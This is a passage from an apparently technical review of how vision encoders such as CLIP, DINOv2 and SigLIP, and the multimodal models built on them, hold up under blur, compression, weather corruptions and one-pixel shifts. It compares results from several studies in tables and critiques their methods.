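Radii are harder to compare between encoders, which may differ in how far apart they place their classes. A 10° movement changes the label if the boundary with another class is 5° away, but not if it is 20° away. Liu and colleagues do not adjust for this spacing, so a larger radius means that an encoder's output moves further, but not necessarily that its users will see more errors.

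### What the classifiers lose

Liu and colleagues measured errors with two classifiers, zero-shot CLIP with the ViT-L/14 encoder and a linear probe on DINOv2's largest encoder, ViT-g/14. They tested both on ImageNet and on Food101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes. Each figure for altered pictures is an average over the five strengths of the alteration.

| Change | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
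|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 84.6% | 87.4% | 91.2% |
| Brightness | 66.3% | 85.7% | 88.4% | 90.8% |
| Contrast | 67.3% | 86.4% | 90.9% | 91.8% |
| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% | 81.7% | 87.0% |
| Elastic stretching | 63.5% | 85.0% | 87.2% | 89.6% |
| Fog | 66.0% | 86.1% | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0% | 85.7% | 86.6% | 89.7% |
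| Frosted-glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% | 82.9% | 87.3% |

Blur and frost do the most damage. CLIP loses 9.4 points on ImageNet under glass blur, and DINOv2 loses 4.4 under defocus blur. The contrast change costs DINOv2 only 0.2 points on ImageNet. On Food101, frost is the worst change for both classifiers, at 12.7 points for CLIP and 9.1 for DINOv2. (The paper's text gives DINOv2's loss as 3.3 points, which is the table's figure for brightness.)

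On ImageNet, DINOv2 loses an average of 1.9 points over the nine changes, and CLIP loses 4.5. But DINOv2 also makes far fewer errors on clean pictures, and in each model's worst case the error rate rises by a similar proportion. Defocus blur raises DINOv2's error rate from 13.4% to 17.8%, an increase of a third, and glass blur raises CLIP's from 31.6% to 41.0%, an increase of 30%. On Food101, frost multiplies the error rate of both classifiers by about 2.5.

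The two classifiers differ in more than pretraining. DINOv2's encoder has almost four times as many parameters as CLIP's, and its classifier learned from labelled images. CLIP's starting accuracy of 68.4% is 7 points below the 75.5% that other researchers measured for the same encoder, probably because Liu and colleagues used simpler text prompts for the classes.

Averaging over strengths also hides the worst results. If the loss under glass blur grew in equal steps from zero at the weakest setting, CLIP would lose about 19 points at the strongest, twice the average. A small average loss may only mean that the range of strengths was mild. Liu and colleagues' contrast change leaves 30% to 70% of the original contrast. At ImageNet-C's strongest contrast setting, by comparison, Cha and colleagues' small ViT-S got most pictures wrong.

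Even the ranking of the alterations depends on their strength. In *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP*, Dahal, Murad and Rahimi (2025) measured how far nine alterations move the embeddings of a smaller CLIP model, and noise moved them furthest by a wide margin. In Liu and colleagues' table, noise is one of CLIP's smaller problems. But Dahal and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.44 to 0.88 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, while Liu and colleagues went no higher than 0.10.

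Within one encoder, the radius is a good guide to which changes reduce accuracy most. Across the nine changes, the correlation between average radius and accuracy loss on ImageNet and Food101 lies between 0.89 and 0.93 for DINOv2, and is 0.92 and 0.94 for CLIP. The rankings can still differ, since defocus blur moves CLIP's ImageNet embeddings the most but glass blur lowers accuracy more. A developer without labelled pictures could still use the radius to choose which changes to test properly.

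Liu and colleagues also predict accuracy for individual pictures. They fit a straight line from radius to accuracy on half of the test pictures, apply it to the other half, and report small errors. They don't compare these errors with those from predicting the average accuracy for every picture, which can also be small when most answers are right. It is therefore unclear how much the radius improves predictions for a single picture.

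The study describes its six encoders as "generally non-robust". That may be a fair warning to users, but all six are web-scale models. Without a network trained only on ImageNet for comparison, we can't tell whether web-scale pretraining made these losses larger or smaller.

### A repair for JPEG compression

Liu and colleagues also tried to make CLIP's embeddings steadier by fine-tuning the ViT-L/14 encoder on 20,000 ImageNet pictures without their labels. If f is the original encoder and f′ is the one in training, the two parts of the loss are

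L₁ = −average of cos(f′(x), f′(P(x, k))),

L₂ = −average of cos(f(x), f′(x)).

Training minimises the loss L₁ + λL₂, where λ sets the weight of the second term. L₁ falls as the embeddings of a picture and its compressed version become more similar. L₂ keeps the embeddings of clean pictures close to those from the old encoder, so that classifiers built on that encoder still work.

| Encoder | Average radius under JPEG compression | Accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures |
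|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.084 | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 0 | 0.01 | 0.16% |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 0.5 | 0.05 | 66.6% |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 1 | 0.06 | 68.0% |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 5 | 0.07 | 68.3% |

With λ = 0, the encoder's embeddings move very little, but its accuracy is close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. L₁ does not prevent the encoder from giving every picture the same embedding, and it apparently learned to do roughly that. With λ = 1, the radius falls by more than a quarter and clean accuracy falls by 0.4 points.

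The radius also fell on Food101, which was not used in fine-tuning. But the only distortion tested after fine-tuning was JPEG compression, the same one used in training. Since augmentation tends to help mainly with distortions like those in training, there is little reason to expect the fine-tuned encoder to handle frost or glass blur better. Liu and colleagues also report accuracy after fine-tuning only for clean pictures, so it is unknown how much of the 3.3 points CLIP lost on ImageNet under compression is recovered.

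Fine-tuning can also remove some of CLIP's effective robustness. The second part of the loss should limit this, but it holds only the embeddings of ImageNet photographs in place, and there was no test on sketches or artworks.

### CLIP beside networks trained on ImageNet

*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) includes the kind of baseline that Liu and colleagues lack. It compares 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 models that had no image-text pretraining, most of them trained only on ImageNet. The main test uses ten of the difficulty factors labelled in ImageNet-X. For each factor, it plots each model's accuracy on the affected pictures against its overall accuracy, as is done for effective robustness.

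CLIP models did better than their overall accuracy predicted on six of the ten factors: unusual colour, texture or shape, objects smaller or larger than usual, and unusual subtypes of a class. They did worse than predicted on unusual poses and partly visible objects. On unusual backgrounds, they followed the same trend as the other models.

CLIP has an advantage over ordinary networks on some kinds of difficulty but not others. The quantity of data didn't explain this pattern, since models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs all fell on the same line for each factor. Models trained on OpenAI's own collection fell on a different line. The LAION models did relatively better on unusual shapes, and OpenAI's on unusual poses and backgrounds. This fits Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the source of the images matters most.

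None of these ten factors is blur or compression. Tu and colleagues ran a test more relevant to blur, which measures whether models recognise objects by shape or by texture. Each test picture combines the outline of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of correct answers that follow the outline. CLIP models had a higher shape bias than the other groups, but fine-tuning on ImageNet removed much of it. For a CLIP ViT-B/32, it fell from 0.575 to 0.401.

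The two types of blur are among the worst changes for CLIP in Liu and colleagues' table. Blur removes fine texture before it removes outlines, which should help a model that relies on outlines, so the result suggests that shape bias is at best a partial protection. It may still help, since ordinary networks might lose even more under the same blur.

The fine-tuning method matters here too. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned the same ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with CLIP's own contrastive loss instead of the usual classification loss, shape bias hardly changed (0.561). Both methods used the same ImageNet photographs, so the photographs themselves probably did not push the model towards texture.

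### Model size, design and training method

Most surprisingly, Liu and colleagues found that larger CLIP encoders were usually less stable than smaller ones. ViT-L/14 had a larger average radius than ViT-B/16 for every change on every dataset, and the largest ResNet had a larger radius than the smallest with few exceptions. The trend reversed for DINOv2, where ViT-g/14 was always more stable than ViT-L/14. Liu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the difference in training method.

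That is possible, but other differences could produce the same pattern. The larger of the two CLIP transformers also uses smaller image patches (14 pixels instead of 16), while both DINOv2 encoders use 14-pixel patches. Meta trained only the largest DINOv2 model from scratch and trained the smaller ones to imitate it, so the only DINOv2 comparison is between a teacher and its student.

Another possible explanation for the CLIP trend is that larger encoders make more use of fine detail, which compression and blur destroy first. Tu and colleagues' figures suggest this, though nobody seems to have tested it directly. Among models trained on 80 million LAION pairs, ViT-L/14 had a shape bias of 0.54, compared with 0.63 for the smaller ViT-B/32, which uses coarser patches. When developers fine-tuned CLIP models at a higher image resolution, ImageNet accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, but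 shape bias fell in all seven comparisons. For the largest of these models, ViT-H/14, it fell from 0.51 at 224 pixels to 0.42 at 336.

The extra movement in larger CLIP models does not always lead to more changed answers. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) measured how often corruption changes a zero-shot model's label in six areas of application. On Food-101, which Liu and colleagues also used, the smaller ViT-B/16 changed its label 23% more often than the larger ViT-L/14. It also changed its label more often in three other areas, by between 18% and 40%, and less often in the remaining two.

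On food photographs, the larger encoder's embeddings moved further but its labels changed less often. The two studies used partly different corruptions, so their results don't clearly contradict each other. They do fit the earlier concern about the radius, because a larger encoder may place the classes further apart, which would let its embeddings move more without crossing a boundary. The flip rate matters more to someone who uses the labels, and by that measure the evidence mostly favours the larger CLIP model.

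A software setting may have affected these ratios. Koddenbrock and colleagues list ViT-L/14 twice, with two versions of the activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input. They conclude that one version, QuickGELU, makes the model more robust. But OpenAI trained CLIP with QuickGELU and seems to have released only one ViT-L/14 for images of this size. The other entry is probably the same model run with the wrong formula, which would explain why its accuracy on clean medical images is 85% instead of 97%. If ViT-B/16 also ran with the wrong formula, the comparison between sizes is still fair, but both models did worse than they should have.

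Network design also matters when the training data are the same. OpenAI trained CLIP vision transformers and CLIP ResNets, which are convolutional, on the same image-text pairs. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the transformers had smaller radii than ResNets of roughly similar size under all nine changes. Koddenbrock and colleagues also found that ViT-B/16 made fewer errors than ResNet-50 under corruption in all six areas.

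Tu and colleagues found, however, that the convolutional CLIP models were more stable than the transformers under corruptions that take account of a scene's depth, such as blur that varies with each object's distance from the camera. They also found that careful selection of the training pairs made the transformer models more robust to these corruptions. Which design is more stable therefore depends on the type of change.

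The training method made no consistent difference between CLIP's and DINOv2's ViT-L/14 encoders, which have the same design and size. Under JPEG compression, the average radius on ImageNet was 0.084 for CLIP and 0.038 for DINOv2. Under defocus blur, it was 0.108 for CLIP and 0.146 for DINOv2. DINOv2 was steadier under six of the nine changes and less steady under defocus blur, elastic stretching and frost. Its weakness under defocus blur is odd, because DINOv2 is trained to give matching outputs for crops of an image, some of which are blurred. Heavy augmentation therefore doesn't seem to fully explain DINOv2's good scores on ImageNet-C.

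### Driving and five other areas

Koddenbrock and colleagues wanted to test models on the corruptions likely to occur in a particular area of use. They gave GPT-4o a description of each area and a list of possible alterations, and asked it to choose the relevant ones. It chose rain and shadows for driving, for example, and clouds for satellite images. They repeated this ten times per area and kept the majority choice. The method yields plausible corruptions but doesn't measure how often they occur in real images.

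The driving pictures come from KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded from a car. Koddenbrock and colleagues cropped single objects from these scenes and had each model classify them as car, person, tram or truck. The medical task is to name the type of scan, not to make a diagnosis. The people task is to name the emotion in small greyscale pictures of faces.

The study compared CLIP with two other contrastive image-text models, both from Google, SigLIP (the predecessor of SigLIP 2) and ALIGN. The error ratio in the table is the model's error rate under corruption divided by CLIP's, averaged over the corruptions, so a value above 1 means more errors than CLIP.

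| Area | CLIP ViT-L/14, clean accuracy | SigLIP B/16, clean accuracy | SigLIP error ratio | ALIGN, clean accuracy | ALIGN error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 74% | 80% | 1.09 | 86% | 1.05 |
| Food photographs | 86% | 53% | 2.21 | 65% | 1.92 |
| Manufacturing | 80% | 71% | 1.16 | 80% | 1.16 |
| Medical scans | 97% | 59% | 3.42 | 71% | 2.64 |
| Faces | 60% | 58% | 1.14 | 65% | 1.20 |
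| Satellite pictures | 85% | 76% | 1.77 | 75% | 1.75 |

CLIP makes the fewest errors under corruption in every area, and Koddenbrock and colleagues call it the most robust of the three models, but in several areas it was already more accurate before corruption. On medical scans, SigLIP makes over three times as many errors as CLIP under corruption, but corruption adds about as many errors for SigLIP as for CLIP (a ratio of 0.99). The CLIP model tested is also considerably larger than the SigLIP model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

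On the driving pictures, CLIP has the lowest clean accuracy but makes the fewest errors under corruption. Corruption adds about 6 times as many errors for SigLIP as for CLIP, and about 10 times as many for ALIGN. These ratios are high because CLIP's average accuracy hardly falls. If one treats the corruptions as a single average one, the ratios imply that accuracy drops from 74% to roughly 72% for CLIP, from 80% to about 70% for SigLIP and from 86% to about 71% for ALIGN. All three models then have nearly the same accuracy, and ALIGN loses its 12-point lead over CLIP.

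On these pictures, however, SigLIP and ALIGN changed their labels less often than CLIP, at 0.88 and 0.91 times its rate. If ALIGN lost around 15 points of accuracy, it must have changed a substantial share of its labels, and CLIP changed slightly more. Many of CLIP's changes must therefore have cancelled out in the average or swapped one wrong label for another, so its stable average accuracy would not help a car that relied on individual labels. This comparison is approximate because the accuracy figures weight the four classes equally, while the flip rates weight each picture equally.

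Even the clean scores are far too low for a real vehicle. A driving system would use a model trained on labelled street scenes, and might use a web-scale encoder only as its starting point. The results are more useful as a warning against choosing a model by its clean scores alone. A developer who did that with these three models would have picked ALIGN, whose advantage disappeared in bad conditions.

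These failures can vary widely between models. ALIGN is more accurate than CLIP and SigLIP on clean faces, but slight noise reduces its accuracy almost to chance while barely affecting the other two.

### Estimating depth

Liu and colleagues tested depth estimation, which needs more from an encoder than a label because the model must predict the distance from the camera at every pixel. They ran DINOv2's ViT-g/14, with the depth predictor that Meta released for it, on 654 indoor pictures from the NYU-Depth V2 dataset. The model's typical error (root mean square) on clean pictures is 0.35 metres.

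Most of the nine changes have little effect on the error. It is unchanged after the contrast change, and it is 0.37 metres after compression and 0.39 after defocus blur. Frost raises it by about a third, to 0.47. Frost also moves the embeddings of these indoor pictures furthest, so the change with the largest radius is again the most harmful.

The small increase in error under elastic stretching, to 0.38 metres, may not be entirely due to the encoder. Stretching moves objects within the picture, but Liu and colleagues compare the prediction with the depth map of the original scene, so even a perfect model would seem to make errors near the edges of objects.

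### Models that answer questions about pictures

Many people now use these encoders through multimodal language models, which take images and text and reply in text. A common design passes the output of a CLIP or SigLIP encoder through a small connecting network into a language model. The language model might use context to compensate for a damaged image, or it might fill the gaps with plausible guesses.

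In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026) applied ImageNet-C-style corruptions to the pictures in 11 tests of large multimodal models. They grouped the corruptions into noise, blur, weather and digital damage, and used the third and fifth of five strengths. The next table shows results at the highest strength for two of the tests. VQAv2 contains short questions about photographs, and TextVQA contains questions that require reading text in the picture. LLaVA is an open multimodal model, shown here in two versions that share a language model but have different encoders. Qwen2.5-VL is a newer open model with its own encoder, which Parikh and colleagues trained further on LLaVA's data.

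| Model and test | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP, VQAv2 | 76.7% | 69.4% | 67.8% | 71.4% | 70.9% |
| LLaVA with SigLIP, VQAv2 | 76.3% | 66.9% | 65.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, VQAv2 | 82.2% | 58.8% | 65.7% | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| LLaVA with CLIP, TextVQA | 46.1% | 35.0% | 24.8% | 38.1% | 37.5% |
| LLaVA with SigLIP, TextVQA | 49.6% | 35.9% | 24.4% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
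| Qwen2.5-VL, TextVQA | 81.8% | 34.1% | 33.9% | 70.9% | 58.9% |

Blur harms reading text in images more than answering general questions about them. Under the strongest blur, LLaVA with CLIP loses 8.9 points on VQAv2 but almost half its score on TextVQA. Some of the TextVQA loss is unavoidable, since strong blur makes small letters illegible for people as well, but Parikh and colleagues did not measure human performance. The modest VQAv2 loss may also understate how much blur impairs the model's vision, because a model can often guess the answer to a short question from its wording.

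The two versions of LLaVA allow a fairly direct comparison of encoders because they share a language model and training recipe, and the encoder stays frozen. In both tests, the SigLIP version loses more than the CLIP version under all four kinds of corruption, even though its encoder is larger and receives larger images. On TextVQA, it starts 3.5 points ahead but loses most or all of that lead under noise, blur and digital damage. SigLIP's successor, SigLIP 2, also had a relatively high error on ImageNet-C for its clean accuracy.

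Qwen2.5-VL scores highest of the three models on clean pictures in both tests, but under the strongest noise its VQAv2 score falls by 23.4 points and ends up more than 10 points below that of LLaVA with CLIP. At the middle strength, it scores 73.5%, slightly below LLaVA's 74.3%. On TextVQA, it loses more than half its score under noise and blur, but it still scores about 9 points above both LLaVA versions under blur and at least 30 points above them in bad weather. A model that reads fine detail well may lose more when that detail disappears, which could explain the large losses, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the many other differences between the models.

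Parikh and colleagues mainly wanted to improve these models. They add noise to some of the visual features passed to the language model, hide a few others, and train the model to recover the originals. This raises scores on both clean and corrupted images in most tests, but the gap between the two narrows only slightly. On VQAv2 under the strongest noise, the drop in score shrinks from 7.3 to 6.2 points for LLaVA with CLIP, and from 23.4 to 22.8 for Qwen2.5-VL.

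A much smaller experiment compares two models meant for phones and other devices. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, blurred 100 pictures on which both models had answered correctly. The models were SmolVLM2, which has 500 million parameters and a SigLIP encoder, and Qwen2.5-VL, with its numbers rounded to 4 bits to save memory. Both fell from 100% to 97%. With so few pictures, the true loss could be anywhere from 0 to about 7 points, and the results don't show whether blur affects one model more than the other.

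Even the drop of 3 points is hard to interpret, because the pictures were chosen so that both models start at 100% and their scores can only fall. Erol also ran Qwen2.5-VL without the rounding on the same pictures, and it got 97% right before any blur. Changing the numerical precision alone therefore lowered the score by as much as the blur did.

Errors on damaged pictures would be less dangerous if the model's confidence fell along with its accuracy. Tu and colleagues tested how well CLIP's confidence matched its accuracy under changes of style and source, but not under blur or compression. Before correction, some CLIP models did worse on this than ordinary networks. After the researchers adjusted a single parameter using ordinary ImageNet pictures, zero-shot CLIP did better than the other models, including on unfamiliar pictures. Multimodal models may be harder to correct. On 2,000 clean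 pictures from VQAv2, the rounded Qwen2.5-VL gave its answers an average probability of 0.999, but only 55.6% were right. Since it was almost equally confident in every answer, no threshold on that probability could separate the damaged pictures it misreads from those it reads correctly.

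## Moving an image by one pixel: OpenCLIP and DINOv2

Blur and compression destroy detail that an encoder may need, but shifting a 224-pixel-wide picture by one pixel removes only one column at one edge and adds another at the opposite edge. The remaining 99.6% of the picture just changes position. Shifman and Weiss tested whether OpenCLIP and DINOv2 give the same output before and after such a shift. They found that one pixel can significantly change the representation of about 40% of pictures. The class label changes far less often, but the two web-scale models' labels are no more stable than those of the best ordinary network trained on ImageNet alone.

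### Shifts, crops and two kinds of output

Shifman and Weiss resized each image to 256 × 256 pixels and took a 224 × 224 crop, as is usual for ImageNet. They then shifted the image by moving the crop. This is realistic because part of the scene leaves the view on one side and another enters on the other, as when a camera turns slightly. Many earlier studies used cyclic translation, in which the pixels that leave on one side reappear on the other. Cyclic shifts simplify the mathematics because they preserve every pixel, but ordinary cameras don't produce them, and they leave a visible seam where the two edges meet.

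A model could reasonably change its answer if a shift pushed the object out of view. To rule this out, the researchers randomly sampled 1,000 images in which the object lies inside every possible 224-pixel crop.

Let T(I, Δ) be picture I shifted by Δ, and let f be the model's output. Consistency is

C = E<sub>I,Δ</sub>[f(I) = f(T(I, Δ))],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't, and E is the average over pictures and randomly chosen shifts. Worst-shift robustness is

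R = E<sub>I</sub>[min<sub>Δ</sub> (f(I) = f(T(I, Δ)))].

The minimum is 0 as soon as any of the allowed shifts (eight, for one pixel) changes the output.

Shifman and Weiss applied both measures to the class label and to the result of a search, in which they compared the picture's embedding with those of 1,300 other images of the same class and recorded which image was closest. They used the search to test the embedding itself, not only one classifier built on it. The search also measures an embedding's movement relative to the spacing of the images, because a movement counts only if it changes which image is closest. Liu and colleagues' radius has no such natural scale.

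### Changed neighbours and changed labels

The table shows the share of pictures whose output changes, which is 100% minus either consistency or worst-shift robustness. ConvNeXt-T and ConvNeXt-L are small and large versions of ConvNeXt. AFC is a version of ConvNeXt-T redesigned so that cyclic shifts don't change its output.

| Model | Accuracy | Label changes, random shift | Label changes, worst shift | Closest image changes, random shift | Closest image changes, worst shift |
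|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| OpenCLIP, 2 billion pairs | 69.3% | 5.6% | 14.6% | 18.0% | 43.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 83.5% | 2.1% | 5.7% | 13.7% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T, ImageNet | 78.3% | 3.9% | 10.2% | 16.9% | 40.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 24.0% | 53.7% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 76.3% | not reported | not reported | 29.0% | 62.8% |
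| AFC, ImageNet | 74.9% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 10.2% |

The 40% in the headline comes from the last column for DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, which gives results for the more sensitive output under the worst of eight shifts. For a class label under a random shift, the figures are 2.4% and 5.6%.

A changed search result may reflect only a tiny movement of the embedding. All 1,300 candidates belong to the same class, so several may be almost equally close to the test picture. If the two closest have cosine similarities of 0.812 and 0.811, a movement far too small to affect any label can swap them. Shifman and Weiss's examples fit this explanation. For a picture of a baby with a lens cap, they embedded all 1,024 crops that fit in the larger image, and every crop retrieved one of the same four images, all of which resembled the test picture. Shifman and Weiss did not report how close the top candidates'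 similarities usually were, so it is hard to say how many of the changed results came from near-ties.

The rate also depends on the pictures. On Places365, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and harbours, the worst one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's closest image in 25% of cases, compared with 38% on ImageNet. These rates matter to a developer who uses the embedding to find a single best match, for instance to recognise a place from a stored photograph, but the problem is much smaller for someone who needs only the class.

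Label changes are concentrated in a minority of pictures. If each of the eight shifts changed OpenCLIP's label independently in 5.6% of cases, about 37% of pictures would change label under at least one shift, but the measured rate is 14.6%. For both OpenCLIP and DINOv2, a picture whose label changes under any of the eight shifts does so under about three of them on average, assuming that the random shifts were drawn evenly from the eight. These pictures are presumably close to the boundary between two classes.

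A changed label is not always a new error, because the model may already have been wrong. Shifman and Weiss didn't separate the two cases, but DINOv2 labels 84.1% of their pictures correctly and changes its label on 6.6%, so it is right at all nine positions on at least 77.5%. For OpenCLIP the minimum is 54.7%.

Larger shifts change more labels. When Shifman and Weiss allowed any shift of up to nine pixels, the worst one changed DINOv2's label for 15.8% of pictures and OpenCLIP's for 34.7%. A random shift of that size changed DINOv2's label only 4.1% of the time.

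In 2018, Azulay and Weiss measured rates of 5 to 14% for ordinary crops using a single shift fixed in advance, so their rates are comparable with the random-shift column, not the headline figure. By that comparison, the newer models do better, DINOv2 considerably so, although the two studies used different pictures.

### How the web-scale models compare with ImageNet networks

With only 1,000 pictures, some of the differences in the table could be chance. The standard error of a share p measured on N pictures is √(p(1 − p)/N). For DINOv2's 6.6% it is √(0.066 × 0.934/1000), or about 0.8 percentage points, and for OpenCLIP's 14.6% it is 1.1. (The published figures have two decimal places, which 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes cannot produce. Shifman and Weiss may have averaged over several starting positions per picture, which would make the true error slightly smaller.)

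DINOv2 changes its label 0.9 points more often than ConvNeXt-L, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.1 points, so we can't tell which is steadier. We also can't rank OpenCLIP and ResNet-50, which differ by 1.1 points with a standard error of 1.6. DINOv2 changes its label 7 points less often than ResNet-50 and 8 points less often than OpenCLIP. Those differences are more than five times the standard error, so they can't be due to sampling. DINOv2 is also steadier than ConvNeXt-T by 3.7 points, which is about three standard errors and probably a real difference.

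So a convolutional network trained on 1.3 million labelled images matches DINOv2, which was trained on over 100 times as many images, and a ResNet-50 matches an OpenCLIP model trained on 2 billion image-text pairs. This is the study's most direct evidence that web-scale data does not remove the problem.

A model's accuracy predicts how often a shift changes its label better than its pretraining does. Among the five models not redesigned for shifts, more accurate models change labels less often, with one exception: DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-L are almost equally accurate, but the slightly more accurate one changes labels more often. Shifman and Weiss note that accuracy contributes to stability when the output is a label. A more accurate model probably leaves fewer images near a decision boundary. DINOv2 was less stable on the harder photographs of ImageNet-A than on ordinary ImageNet images.

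Model size has a similar effect without any web data. Going from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-L, both trained on ImageNet, lowers the rate of label changes from 10.2% to 5.7%.

DINOv2's lead over OpenCLIP on labels may come partly from the difference in classifiers. Shifman and Weiss labelled DINOv2's embeddings with a linear layer, but OpenCLIP's by a vote among the nearest labelled images, which can change when two images swap places near the cut-off. In the search for the closest image, which uses the same method for both encoders, DINOv2's lead shrinks to 5.4 points, about two and a half standard errors. This is a small gain given that DINOv2's training rewards matching outputs for different crops of an image.

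The ordinary vision transformer's results complicate the negative verdict on web-scale training. The worst one-pixel shift changes its closest image for 62.8% of pictures, compared with 37.6% for DINOv2, which is also a vision transformer. Something in DINOv2's training or size made it much more stable. Web-scale data may well have contributed, but the two models also differ in training method and augmentation, and the study doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Large-scale pretraining could therefore have made transformers as stable as good convolutional networks, but no more stable.

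### Why one pixel matters

The sampling theorem, a basic result about turning a continuous signal into a list of numbers, explains much of this sensitivity to small shifts. Samples taken every s pixels can represent only patterns that repeat less often than once every 2s pixels. Finer patterns show up in the samples as coarser patterns that aren't in the image, an effect called aliasing.

Suppose a filter's responses along one row of an image are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. A layer that keeps every second response outputs 1, 1, 1. After a one-pixel shift it outputs 0, 0, 0, so the next layer receives a very different input. Averaging neighbouring responses before discarding half of them gives 0.5 throughout in both cases, which keeps the output stable but loses the fine pattern.

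Vision transformers do the same thing on a larger scale when they cut a picture into patches. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that turning each p × p patch into a vector is equivalent to running a filter over the whole picture and keeping only every p-th response in each direction. With DINOv2's 14-pixel patches, the network keeps one position in 196. Satisfying the sampling theorem would require first blurring away every pattern finer than about 28 pixels, which would remove most of the useful detail.

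Unlike the averaging in the earlier example, turning a patch into a vector need not lose information. A 14 × 14 colour patch has 588 pixel values, and a Large vision transformer represents it with 1,024 numbers. With suitable training, later layers could therefore learn to recognise an object wherever the grid cuts it.

Shifman and Weiss show that DINOv2 does not completely learn invariance to small shifts. They slid the crop sideways across a picture of a golf ball, one pixel at a time for 32 positions, and plotted the probability that the classifier gave to "golf ball". It changed drastically within a few pixels. In similar plots for a black widow spider, a water bottle and a Yorkshire terrier, the probability rose and fell repeatedly, which they attribute to the model's non-overlapping patches. That is plausible, since after 14 pixels the patch grid cuts the object in the same places again.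 Shifman and Weiss chose these pictures as illustrations, so the plots don't show how common such swings are. The swings matter for any system that acts only above a certain confidence, because the probability can cross the threshold while the top label stays the same.

Position encodings, which mark each patch's place in the grid, also make models sensitive to shifts. If an object moves by exactly one patch, its pixels stay the same but their position encodings change. Some newer designs encode only the distance between patches, which removes this problem for whole-patch moves. Michaeli and Soudry note that this approach doesn't help with a one-pixel move, because the contents of the patches change.

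### The case for augmentation

Suriya Gunasekar's 2022 experiments were more encouraging. Without augmentation, networks without convolutions were less accurate than convolutional ones and less robust to shifts. But training on random crops that moved by up to four pixels made every design more robust, and in some cases one or two pixels were enough. Gunasekar took this to suggest that networks can generalise from small shifts in training to larger ones. With heavier augmentation, including erased patches and blends of two images, all the designs reached competitive accuracy on both ordinary and heavily shifted images.

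These findings conflict less with Shifman and Weiss's than they seem to. Gunasekar measured how well accuracy holds up under shifts, and average accuracy can stay constant while some labels go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP were both trained with random crops, and a random one-pixel shift changes DINOv2's label only 2.4% of the time. Shifman and Weiss's results do count against Gunasekar's further suggestion that very large datasets might bring robustness by themselves. ConvNeXt-L reaches the same rate with ImageNet alone, and both models still fail on some pictures when someone searches for the worst shift.

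### Networks designed to ignore shifts

One can build a network so that it must ignore shifts, rather than rely on it to learn this in training. Adaptive sampling leaves the convolutional layers in place but selects which positions to keep based on the image, for example those with the strongest responses. When the image moves by a pixel, the selected positions move with it. Anti-aliasing filters out patterns too fine for the next layer to represent before discarding positions.

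Michaeli and Soudry applied anti-aliasing to a transformer. They replaced the single large step from pixels to patches with several small ones, each preceded by a mild filter, so that the network loses less detail. Because the activation functions, the simple non-linear formulas inside each layer, also create fine patterns, Michaeli and Soudry increased the resolution before each activation, then filtered the output and lowered its resolution again.

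The attention step needed a different solution. Ordinary attention compares every patch with every other and passes the results through a function called softmax, which introduces aliasing when the picture moves by a fraction of a patch. Michaeli and Soudry use a form that computes

output = Q · g(KᵀV),

where Q, K and V are three linear transformations of the patch vectors, with one row per patch, and g is any function of a matrix. Each entry of KᵀV is a sum over all positions in the picture. If the picture shifts cyclically, the terms move but their sum stays the same, and a short argument with Fourier transforms shows that this also holds for fractional shifts. The matrix g(KᵀV) therefore doesn't change, Q moves with the picture, and so does the output. Averaging over positions at the end, or a suitable attention step, then gives a result that doesn't depend on the shift.

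Three versions of XCiT-Small, a 26-million-parameter transformer that already includes some convolutions, were trained on ImageNet. The worst-case column gives the share of images that the model labels correctly under every cyclic shift of up to six whole pixels.

| Version | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Worst-case accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
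| Ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 487 hours |

The alias-free version loses almost no accuracy but takes seven times as long to train. Michaeli and Soudry attribute the slowdown to repeated changes of resolution, which current GPUs handle inefficiently. A sevenfold increase in training time would be a serious obstacle at the scale of DINOv2.

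These guarantees cover cyclic shifts. In realistic shifts, new pixels enter the image and change the sums over positions. The alias-free model still did better than the other transformers in the comparison, including versions of ViT, Swin and CvT, when the crop moved by up to six pixels. The plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy. None of these models had web-scale pretraining.

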